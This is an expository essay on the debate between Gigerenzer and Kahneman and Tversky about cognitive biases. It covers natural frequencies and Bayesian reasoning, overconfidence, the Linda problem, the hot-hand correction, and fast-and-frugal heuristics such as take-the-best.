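Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, put the same facts as counts. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these 10 get a positive result. Of the 990 women without cancer, about 95 also get a positive result. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer:

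8 ÷ (8 + 95) = 0.078

With percentages, one has to subtract the base rate from 1, multiply twice, add and divide, mostly with decimal fractions. With counts, one addition and one division are enough. The counts already include the base rate, so it doesn't have to be entered separately. Only 8 sick women have a positive result because only 10 women were sick.

Such counts come from what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called natural sampling, in which an observer takes cases as they come and does not decide beforehand how many sick and healthy people to include. This condition is essential because choosing the group sizes removes the base rate from the counts. If a researcher tests 100 women with cancer and 100 without it, about 80 and 10 will test positive, so about 89 percent of the positive results will come from women with cancer, however rare the cancer is in the population.

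The two psychologists also argued from evolution that any mental procedure for learning from experience should work on counts, because people and animals have always met events one at a time, whereas percentages are a recent invention. People might fail on percentages although they can reason as Bayes' rule requires, just as a pocket calculator can multiply but fails on Roman numerals.

To test whether counts help, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, each in two versions a week apart. None of the students knew Bayes' rule. An answer was correct only if the number was right, allowing for rounding, and the student's written work showed a valid method. Students solved 16 percent of the problems when given the usual three percentages and 46 percent when given the corresponding counts. A shorter version gave only the figures for everyone who tested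 positive and for those who tested positive and were ill. Students solved 28 percent of these problems with percentages and 50 percent with counts.

The students' written work also showed how they went wrong. The most common wrong method, used in 14 percent of all answers, was to report the share of people who are both ill and positive, which is 0.8 percent in the mammogram problem. This method uses the base rate but leaves out the healthy people who test positive. Another 6 percent of answers gave the hit rate, 80 percent in this example, which is the error that the term "base-rate neglect" suggests. Wrong answers on such problems are therefore poor evidence for any one heuristic unless researchers also look at how people reached them.

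Other researchers reported even larger gains. Sixty students and staff at Harvard Medical School had earlier estimated the chance that a person who tests positive has a disease, given that it affects 1 in 1,000 people and that 5 percent of healthy people also test positive. Almost half answered 95 percent, and only 18 percent gave the expected answer of 2 percent. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the problem to Stanford students, and 12 percent of the 25 who saw the original wording solved it, compared with 76 percent of the 50 who saw a version with counts. When another 25 students also marked the sick and the positive cases on a page of 100 squares, 23 got it right. The new wording also supplied some missing information, including that the people had been chosen by lottery, but Cosmides and Tooby concluded from further versions that the counts mattered more.

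Later studies also found that natural frequencies help, but success rates were lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies improved performance on average. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the pooled success rates as 4 percent with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies, so about three quarters of people still fail with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students may have done better partly because they put in more effort, spending an average of 73 minutes on the first 15 problems.

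Some people fail because they don't use the counts. Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned them back into probabilities and got stuck in the harder calculation. They suspect this is a habit from school, since statistics lessons in Germany mostly use probabilities. Others have trouble with numbers in any form. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* also describes work by Ayal and Beyth-Marom in which success dropped sharply once people had to do more than one operation, even when each was very simple.

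### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results fit their evolutionary account, but they also fit a simpler one, the nested-sets account, which holds that people do better whenever they can see which group is part of which. Natural frequencies make this easy to see, because the 8 women with cancer and a positive result are some of the 10 with cancer, who are some of the 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky explained their health survey in a similar way, and in 1996 they applied the same explanation to Cosmides and Tooby's results.

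One way to separate the accounts is to make the groups easier to see without using counts. The short version of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems did something like this by giving the overlap of the two groups directly, and success with percentages rose from 16 to 28 percent. The short version also saved some arithmetic, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought was the reason for the rise. McDowell and Jacobs found that the advantage of counts was smaller when both formats came with pictures or in the short version, as one would expect if pictures and counts help in much the same way.

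Restating probabilities as percentages of a group does not help. In a second experiment, 15 students at the University of Konstanz worked on problems that gave either probabilities for one person or percentages of a group, such as 80 percent of women with cancer testing positive. In equal numbers of attempts, they found the correct answer by a valid method 66 times with the probabilities and 60 times with the percentages. To help, the numbers have to preserve the sizes of the groups and make the calculation easier.

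The evolutionary account may still be true, but these experiments can be explained without it. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) treats the two accounts as complementary and cites evidence that neither emphasises. Training improves performance with probabilities as well as with natural frequencies, and a minority of people solve the probability versions without help. The paper concludes that people learn several ways of solving such problems, and that counts make some of these easier for beginners to use. That would also explain why Chapman and Liu's less numerate students gained so little.

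### Learning base rates from experience

Most of these experiments give people ready-made statistics, though Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument was about learning from cases. They imagined an experienced physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. Of those 10, 8 had a certain symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. The physician only has to remember the 8 and the 95 to work out that about one in 13 people with the symptom has the disease.

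Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people learn base rates well from experience. They cited an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from four symptoms and learned each time whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. According to Kahneman and Tversky, participants later estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer answered that Gluck and Bower had called base rates "not ignored, only underused", and that David Shanks had repeated the study and found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect. The experiment gives little support to the idea that people learn base rates well from experience, but it doesn't prove that they cannot.

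The other dispute about sampling concerned the engineers and lawyers. Participants may not believe that the descriptions were drawn at random just because they are told so, especially as Kahneman and Tversky had made the descriptions up. Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank therefore let participants draw the descriptions from an urn. Judgements then came closer to Bayes' rule than to complete neglect of the base rate, and Gigerenzer announced that the neglect had disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky noted that in the same data, the answers for all six informative descriptions still missed the correct value in the direction of the stereotype, by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points. Drawing from the urn had reduced the error to a moderate size.

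### Confidence in one's own answers

In a typical study of overconfidence, people answer questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and state how sure they are on a scale from 50 to 100 percent. When they say they are 100 percent sure, they are right about 80 percent of the time, and when they say 90 percent, about 75 percent of the time. Researchers measure the error as

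overconfidence = average confidence − share of correct answers

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suspected that the experimenters' choice of questions produced the gap between confidence and accuracy. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, explain the idea with Australian cities. Suppose someone knows only that Canberra is the capital, and guesses that it is larger than any city it is compared with. Among the 20 largest cities, this cue has a validity of 0.74, because Canberra is larger than 14 of the other 19. A person who relies on it and feels about 75 percent sure is well calibrated. But if an experimenter looking for surprising questions compared Canberra only with the five larger cities, Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, the same person would get every question wrong and look very overconfident.

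The three psychologists tested this by drawing questions at random from all pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Participants got 71.7 percent of these right, with an average confidence of 70.8 percent. On a set of selected general-knowledge questions, they got 52.9 percent right and were 66.7 percent confident.

The selected questions were also much harder, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed most of the gap to that. They cited studies in which randomly drawn but slightly harder questions still produced substantial overconfidence. Overconfidence is large on hard questions, disappears on easy ones and turns into underconfidence on very easy ones, a pattern known as the difficulty effect. Part of this effect comes from how overconfidence is measured. People who can barely do better than guessing have a true success rate of about 50 percent, which is also the lowest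 confidence they can state, so any imprecision in their ratings raises their average stated confidence.

Hertwig and Ortmann report a later review of 130 data sets by Peter Juslin and colleagues. Overconfidence was large on average for selected questions and close to zero for representative ones, even after allowing for difficulty. General-knowledge quizzes are therefore weak evidence that people are overconfident by nature. But Kahneman and Tversky also mentioned overconfidence in forecasts of recessions, medical diagnoses and predictions in bridge tournaments, and nobody picks those events to be misleading.

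People also judge their accuracy differently when asked about a whole set of questions instead of each one. In two of the German experiments, with 80 and 97 participants, average confidence in individual answers exceeded the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. But after every 50 questions the participants also estimated how many they had got right, and these estimates were only 1 and 4 points too low. In an earlier study by Ruth May, students answered 72 percent of questions about psychology correctly. Their average confidence was 81 percent, but they thought they had got only 63 percent right, so asking about the whole set changed a 9-point overestimate into an underestimate of the same size.

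Gigerenzer's explanation for the difference was that people draw on different experience for the two questions, such as what they know about cities for one and how they have done on earlier tests for the other. Kahneman and Tversky similarly distinguished an inside view, which looks at the particular case, from an outside view, which treats it as one of many. For example, students underestimate how long a project will take them, even though they know they usually do. The two sides largely agreed on the facts here, but disagreed about whether a person who is 90 percent sure of each answer and right 75 percent of the time has made an error.

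### How the effects have fared since

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, tested their disagreement about Linda together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their 2001 experiments asked for counts and gave mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the work with 1,032 people recruited online (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). Each person saw only one question about Linda. On average, those asked about bank tellers estimated that 9.9 out of 100 women like her were bank tellers, while those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" estimated 18.8. Hertwig had suggested that people might take "and" to add the two groups together, so other participants read "bank tellers and are feminists". Their average was 19.6, so this ambiguity did not cause the effect.

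The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a Bohemian family, but this time the error did not appear. The average estimates were 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 "Republicans and artists" out of 100 such men. One possible reason is that artists did not fit James nearly as well as feminists fitted Linda. People thought that 58 in 100 women like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 in 100 men like James were artists. Earlier research by Frank Yates and Bruce Carlson found that the error is most common when one part of the combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely. The Linda effect is therefore robust, even with counts and separate groups, but it does not occur with every description.

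People also make conjunction errors in tasks that don't describe a person. In one task, a player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with 2 blue and 8 red. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with 8 blue and 2 red. The player's chance is 20 percent and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. In a 2005 study, 29 percent of adults thought the team more likely to win when the single player had a poor chance, and 9 percent did when the player had a good one. These errors are rarer than in the Linda problem, but misreading a description can't explain them.

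*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports three preregistered studies, with 288 adults in all, that used both kinds of task. Adults who made more errors about chips also made more errors about people, which suggests a partly shared cause. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips. This fits the idea that judgements of people begin with a quick impression that more careful thought can correct, while the chip problem may require a rule that some people don't know or don't apply. The two kinds of error were also linked in children of 10 and 11, but not in younger children. One would expect such a change with age if people judge by resemblance to types they have learned about.

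Neglect of base rates has varied more. Gigerenzer collected replications of Kahneman and Tversky's question about Dick, whose description gave no clue to his profession. If participants had used the base rates fully, those told that 70 of the 100 people were engineers should have put the chance that Dick was an engineer about 40 percentage points higher than those told 30. The observed differences ranged from zero, as in the original study, to 37 points, though every study had told participants in words that the draw was random. Complete neglect is therefore not a consistent finding, and Kahneman and Tversky's milder claim of 1996 has held up better.

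Even the direction of the error depends on the task. Kopp (2025) points out that researchers have traditionally studied conservatism with abstract problems about urns, and base-rate neglect with realistic stories. An urn problem may draw attention to the starting probabilities, and a story to the person described. This would explain why Ward Edwards found people conservative, while Kahneman and Tversky soon afterwards found that people neglected base rates.

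## By what standard is a judgement an error?

Experiments can show how many people rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", but whether those people are wrong depends on the standard used to judge their answers. Gigerenzer disputed that standard as well as the data, and his objections apply to many of the studies that compare people's answers with the rules of probability.

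### Does the conjunction rule apply to Linda?

Statisticians disagree about what a probability is. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, so they can give a probability to a unique event such as the result of the next election. Frequentists define it as the share of cases in a long series, so a unique event has none. The frequentist Richard von Mises wrote that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. By that reasoning, the probability that Linda is a bank teller has no meaning either. Gigerenzer wrote in 1996 that Kahneman and Tversky could hold whatever view of probability they liked, but should not impose it on their participants as a norm.

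Gigerenzer also objected that the conjunction rule ignores the content of the question, since it gives the same answer whatever the description of Linda says. He thought sensible people use the description to work out what the question means. The Oxford English Dictionary gives "plausible" as one meaning of "probable", and a feminist bank teller may well be the more plausible character. Some people may also read "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as "if she is a bank teller, she is active in the feminist movement". The conjunction rule does not limit how likely that is. Gigerenzer cited studies in which 10 to 20 percent of participants seemed to read "and" in this way, and 20 to 50 percent took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist.

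Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. Following the conjunction rule only requires saying which of two things is more likely, without giving a number to either. The rule also rests on logic, since Linda can't be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. They added that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would call the opposite claim false rather than meaningless, even though it concerns only one person.

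Gigerenzer replied with the example of a patient on the verge of death. One could sensibly say that this patient is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year. But on that reading the two periods don't overlap, so the answer doesn't break the rule. The example shows that people may answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind, but not that two things can be more likely together than one of them alone.

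Kahneman and Tversky's simplest case was a speaker who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite. They considered this a plain mistake in the everyday use of probabilities. Someone who acted on these numbers would also lose money. They would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and another 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.98 to get back $1 in any weather. The loss is certain even though tomorrow happens only once, so it makes sense to have some standard for unique events, whether or not the numbers are called probabilities.

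Bets also avoid the ambiguity of the word "probable". A bet that Linda is a bank teller wins whenever a bet that she is a feminist bank teller wins, and it also wins if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Most participants still preferred the bet on the feminist bank teller, which decision theorists call a dominated option because it can never do better and may do worse.

Tversky and Kahneman's dice game is stronger evidence, because students played it for real money. They could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so the shorter one must turn up whenever the longer one does. About two thirds of the students chose the longer one, which has a larger share of green and so looks more like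 the die.

Gigerenzer's objections are weak here. Frequentists accept probabilities for rolls of a die, and the players only had to pick a sequence to bet on. Most players made an error by either side's standards. In the Linda problem, misreadings explain some of the answers, but results from the reworded versions suggest that they don't explain most of them. The frequentist objection also doesn't apply to all of Kahneman and Tversky's work. By their count, 2 of the 12 biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of single events. Gigerenzer counted 5 of 13, which is still a minority.

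The same disagreement arose over confidence. Gigerenzer had argued that one can't compare confidence in a single answer with the share of correct answers, because they are different kinds of thing. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that most experiments tell participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. They argued that a patient would have good reason to be upset with a surgeon who was 99 percent confident of a complete recovery but was right only 75 percent of the time when that confident. The example is a convincing defence of calibration as a norm, because patients use such numbers to decide whether to have an operation.

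### Could most people be wrong about how to reason?

Kahneman and Tversky had defended the conjunction rule by appealing to what most people think about the chance of dying within a week. Gigerenzer found this puzzling because they wanted to show that people's intuitions go wrong. He said it brought them close to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had made ordinary intuition the final standard of rationality.

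In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), Cohen argued that it cannot. Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, sets out the reasoning. People justify a rule of inference by comparing it with their intuitions about particular cases, and they revise both until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. A theory of people's ability to reason starts from the same intuitions, so the norms must match the ability. On this view, people make mistakes only in the way that fluent speakers sometimes stumble over a sentence.

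Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a serious difficulty for the view that reflective agreement is all that justifies a rule of reasoning. Some people still accept the gambler's fallacy after thinking it over. On this view, the fallacy is a good rule for them, even though each toss of a coin is independent of the last. People may have to start from their intuitions when they look for norms, but some rules of reasoning also lead to predictions that turn out true or false.

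Cohen's view can also be tested. If errors are passing slips, people who err on one task should be no more likely to err on another. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students several reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an argument with an unbelievable conclusion is valid, or choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Scores on different tasks correlated with one another at about 0.25 to 0.40. They also correlated with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at 0.47 for the arguments and 0.39 for the cards in one study. Passing slips would not produce these correlations, so some of the errors must come from lasting differences between people.

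Stanovich and West also used such differences to test the norms. The idea came from Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested in 1974 that people who understand a sound principle better should accept it more readily. Slovic and Tversky had tested this with a principle of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice. Participants who read arguments for and against the principle did not move towards it, which counts against the principle as a norm for that problem.

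In one of Stanovich and West's studies of the Linda problem, 29 of 150 students followed the conjunction rule, and their average SAT score was 82 points higher than that of the other 121. This is evidence against the view that choosing the feminist bank teller reflects a more intelligent reading of the question. But it isn't proof, because students with high scores may just have had more practice with questions in which only the logic matters.

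The method is also less helpful for other biases. Overconfidence had almost no correlation with SAT scores. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations between intelligence and various tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for only about 4 to 12 percent of the differences between people in performance on these tasks. Many highly intelligent people therefore make these errors too, and their judgements are an uncertain guide to the right norm.

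### Should a standard count the cost of thinking?

Even a correct rule may be the wrong thing to demand of a person who has little time or a limited memory. Stich remarked that it would be perverse to criticise people for not using a strategy that needs "a brain the size of a blimp". The theory of resource rationality turns this thought into a standard. It holds that the best way to make a judgement is the one with the highest value of

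expected benefit of the answer − cost of the thinking needed to reach it

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues have applied the theory to anchoring. Suppose, for example, that someone starts 32 points away from the truth, each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance, and the effort of each step counts as much as 3 points of error.

| Steps of adjustment | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total |
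|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The best choice is to stop after three steps, 4 points short of the truth. The person will make this error in the same direction every time, so it is a bias in the psychological sense, but correcting it would take more effort than it is worth.

The theory is hard to test unless researchers independently measure how much effort thinking takes, since almost any error looks sensible if one assumes that avoiding it takes enough effort. Anchoring is also somewhat hard for the theory to explain. Participants who could earn money for accuracy should have adjusted further from the anchor, but payment did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. Nor does the theory alone explain why anyone would start from a random number. Stanovich and West found that some students with modest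 test scores gave the textbook answer on every task, so people of ordinary ability could find the right answers, though doing so may have taken more effort than most students thought worthwhile.

Gigerenzer also limits where the rules of rational choice apply. He follows the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms of expected utility theory but thought them suitable only for "small worlds", in which one knows every possible outcome and its consequences. A lottery is a small world, but the launch of a new product is not. In other situations, or "large worlds", nobody can calculate the best decision, or therefore the best compromise between accuracy and effort. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from expected utility theory as a mistake. But it doesn't apply to the players in the dice game, who knew every possible outcome and its consequences.

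### The hot hand

In one well-known case, the researchers' own norm was wrong. Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that players who have just made several shots in a row are more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University, who each took 100 shots from a fixed distance. They assumed that, without a hot hand, players who make half their shots should also make half of the shots that follow three hits in a row. Only one player did significantly better than that, and they concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky cited the belief as an error that persists even when people can see the data.

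Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a mistake in the assumption. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times and records the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
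| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a share. The average of the six is

(1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 5/12

or about 42 percent. The coin still has no memory. Over all the sequences, 8 flips follow a head and 4 of them are heads, which is exactly half. The average share is lower because every sequence counts equally in it, however many flips it contributes. HHH contains two of the four heads that follow a head, but it has no more weight than HTT, which contributes a single tail.

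The same thing happens when researchers calculate each player's share of hits after a streak. Over 100 shots with an even chance of success, the expected share of hits after three hits in a row is about 46 percent, so a player who makes 50 percent of the shots that follow such streaks is doing better than chance. Gigerenzer reports that when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the original data, a substantial number of the players showed a pattern consistent with a hot hand. Across all players, the effect was 11 percentage points, about the difference between an average NBA three-point shooter and the very best.

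The correction changed the result of a famous study that had seemed to show the hot hand is an illusion, and the study is now evidence that it exists, at least in this kind of shooting. The fans Gilovich and colleagues questioned probably still overestimated its size. They expected a player who makes half of all shots to make 61 percent after a hit and 42 percent after a miss.

### The "bias bias"

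Gigerenzer uses the hot hand as one of his main examples in arguing that behavioural economists have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where there are only random errors or none at all. He says they do this because they overlook how small samples differ from large ones, mistake random error for bias, and treat intelligent guesses about a speaker's meaning as failures of logic.

His other example about samples concerns coin tosses. Most people think that heads-heads-tails is more likely than three heads in a row. For exactly three tosses, this is wrong, because the two are equally likely. But in four tosses, 4 of the 16 possible sequences contain heads-heads-tails at least once, and only 3 contain three heads in a row, because the sequence of four heads contains it twice. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing three heads followed by a tail is about 75 percent, compared with about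 50 percent for four heads in a row.

Someone who usually watches long series of tosses could therefore have learned, correctly, that some orders turn up more often than others. But the answers in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments were still wrong, because the question was about families with exactly six children, and there was no longer series in which one order could turn up more often. Gigerenzer himself says that the intuition is a fallacy under that condition. People may have made the mistake by applying the lesson to a case it doesn't fit, which is a better explanation than simple ignorance of chance.

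On random error, Gigerenzer discusses a 1978 study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. This could be because vivid dangers come to mind easily, but random error in the estimates would produce the same pattern through regression towards the average, which Kahneman and Tversky had themselves explained. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and also analysed the results starting from the estimates. When students gave a low figure, the true number was usually higher, which looks like the opposite bias. Random error can produce both patterns, so neither is good evidence of a bias.

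Gigerenzer also reports a new test of the claim that people overestimate how often a letter such as *k* comes first in a word. The original study used five consonants that, unlike most consonants, are more common in third place than in first. When he and two colleagues tested all the consonants, they found no such bias, and ease of recall did not predict people's answers.

The charge of mistaking random error for bias is sound for studies that only plot estimates against true values, but weak for experiments that compare groups. Kahneman and Tversky often compared two judgements for which the truth was the same, and changed only the factor they thought was misleading people. Random error can't explain the effect of the wheel of fortune, for example, since everyone was judging the same percentage. The same reasoning applies to the lists of famous men and women.

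Gigerenzer's examples about meaning come from framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. More patients accept an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. Neither description shows whether patients would do better without the operation, which they need to know, but the doctor's choice of words may be a clue. In experiments by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, when fewer patients survived without treatment than with it, 80 to 94 percent of speakers described the treatment by its survival rate. A listener who takes this wording as a recommendation will therefore often be right.

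A similar point applies to a famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same average result, but most prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one in which 400 will certainly die. Gigerenzer cites several studies in which this difference disappeared when the description of the certain option included both the 200 saved and the 400 not saved. Some people had apparently taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200.

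Inferring more than a speaker literally says is sensible when the speaker has chosen the words to inform, but risky when an advertiser has chosen them to sell.

Gigerenzer's last argument is that the supposed biases seem to do little harm. Rebecca Brown, on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, suggests that consistency is usually thought to matter because it should lead to better predictions and decisions. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence of this in the published research. Over 100 studies had found people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, someone could charge such a person a little for each swap, for ever. None of the studies showed anyone losing money this way. The three also found little or no evidence linking other inconsistencies to lower income, worse health or less happiness.

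Gigerenzer admits that a lack of evidence that biases cause harm does not show that they are harmless. Most of these studies were short experiments that did not measure income or health, so they could hardly have found an effect. The review gives good reason to doubt confident claims that biases ruin lives, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they do.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

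Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that, apart from their rhetoric, the two camps mostly agree. Kahneman and Tversky's central claim was that people's judgements of probability often depart from the right norms, not that they always do. This is compatible with the other side's central claim, that people often judge well, especially when they get their information as counts.

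Samuels and colleagues also point out that Gigerenzer's own work presupposes that people make errors. He reports that 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, and that 87 percent could after learning to turn the percentages into natural frequencies. The philosophers argue that such training could not improve people's answers unless some of the original answers were wrong.

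Gigerenzer argued in a 2024 reply that the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning, not how often people achieve it. He is right about the Linda problem, since the two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to call the answers errors. He is less convincing about the mammogram problem, where he and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if it matched Bayes' rule. Kahneman and Tversky used the same standard, so the disagreement there was factual and concerned which form of the problem helps people meet it.

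Several other disputes are also factual. Researchers can find out how participants understand "and", whether people still make an error after practice, and whether those who make it end up poorer or less healthy. They have made much more progress on the first question than on the last. No experiment can settle whether a degree of belief about one person must obey the rules of probability, whether an inconsistency that never does harm is still an error, or how much effort it is fair to expect of someone. These are questions about norms, though facts such as the sure loss on the two rain tickets are relevant to them.

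Both sides of the hot hand debate agreed on the standard, a comparison with chance, and on the record of hits and misses. The researchers who called the hot hand a fallacy had miscalculated what chance would produce, and nobody published the correction for more than 30 years.

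## How do fast-and-frugal heuristics work, and do people use them?

Gigerenzer called heuristics such as representativeness too vague to test, so his group set out to write each heuristic as a procedure that a computer could run. The group calls these procedures fast and frugal because they need little calculation and little information. A full description covers how people search for information, when they stop searching, and how they then decide.

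| Rule | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Compare two options on one cue at a time, most valid cue first | At the first cue that favours one option | Choose the option it favours |
| Tallying | Compare two options on all the cues, in any order | After the last cue | Choose the option that more cues favour |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Ask yes-or-no questions about a case in a fixed order | At the first answer that leads to an exit | Put the case in the category at that exit |
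| Recognition heuristic | Check whether each of two names is familiar | Straight away, if only one is | Choose the familiar one |
| Gaze heuristic | Watch a flying ball and attend only to the angle of gaze | On reaching the ball | Run faster or slower to keep the angle constant |

Gigerenzer calls the collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox, because people are supposed to pick the rule that suits the situation. Gigerenzer and Brighton list ten rules for which they see good evidence, including Simon's satisficing and imitating what most other people do.

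### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced take-the-best using the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used all 3,403 pairs of the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, and nine yes-or-no cues. For each cue, they calculated its validity and its discrimination rate, the share of pairs in which one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 because Berlin is the largest city, but this cue helps only in the 82 pairs that include Berlin.

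Karlsruhe and Wuppertal are a pair on which take-the-best and tallying disagree.

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate | Karlsruhe | Wuppertal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 0.25 | no | no |
| Football team in the top league | 0.87 | 0.30 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity railway line | 0.78 | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 0.30 | no | no |
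| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | 0.34 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | 0.51 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 0.30 | no | yes |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | 0.27 | no | no |
| Number of cues in favour | | | 3 | 4 |

Take-the-best starts at the top of the table. Neither city is the national capital or a former exposition site, so these cues don't help. Only Karlsruhe has a football team in the top league, so take-the-best stops there and chooses Karlsruhe. Tallying goes through all nine cues and chooses Wuppertal by four to three. Wuppertal had 383,660 inhabitants and Karlsruhe had 275,061, so tallying is right in this case. Adding up the validities instead of counting the cues also gives Wuppertal, by 2.80 to 2.36.

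For other pairs, it is better to stop early. Dortmund and Düsseldorf were both exposition sites, but only Dortmund had a football team in the top league, so take-the-best correctly chooses Dortmund, which was larger by about 23,000 people. Tallying finds five cues in favour of each city, so the choice is a guess. Across whole sets of real data, both rules predicted about as well as standard statistical methods or better.

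Researchers call take-the-best noncompensatory because no number of less valid cues can outweigh the deciding cue. This also makes it frugal. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that across 20 data sets, it looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for tallying.

The rule can also handle gaps in a person's knowledge. In its 1996 form, the search stops when the person knows that one city has a feature and either knows that the other lacks it or doesn't know whether it has it. An earlier version continued until the person knew that one city had the feature and the other lacked it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein changed the rule because an experiment had found that people tend to use the simpler version.

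Take-the-best uses few cues, but someone first has to find out which cues are the most valid, and Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out that this is a lot of work. Checking nine cues on 3,403 pairs takes 30,627 comparisons, far more than tallying needs for any one question. However, take-the-best only requires a person to have some order of cues in mind. That order may come from other people or from limited experience, and it need not be exactly right.

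People who don't know which cues are most valid can use a different stopping rule and keep looking until two cues favour the same option. For Karlsruhe and Wuppertal, they would continue past the football team to the licence plate and the industrial belt, which both favour Wuppertal. Natalia Karelaia showed that this rule works well when people know little about the validity of the cues and information is cheap. Experiments have found that a substantial share of people use it while a problem is new to them.

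### Fast-and-frugal trees

Take-the-best compares two options, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort a single case into one of two categories. For every question except the last, one answer decides the category and the other leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question decide the category.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed for patients admitted with a heart attack:

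1. Has the patient's systolic blood pressure fallen below 91 in the first 24 hours? If so, the risk is high.
2. If not, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

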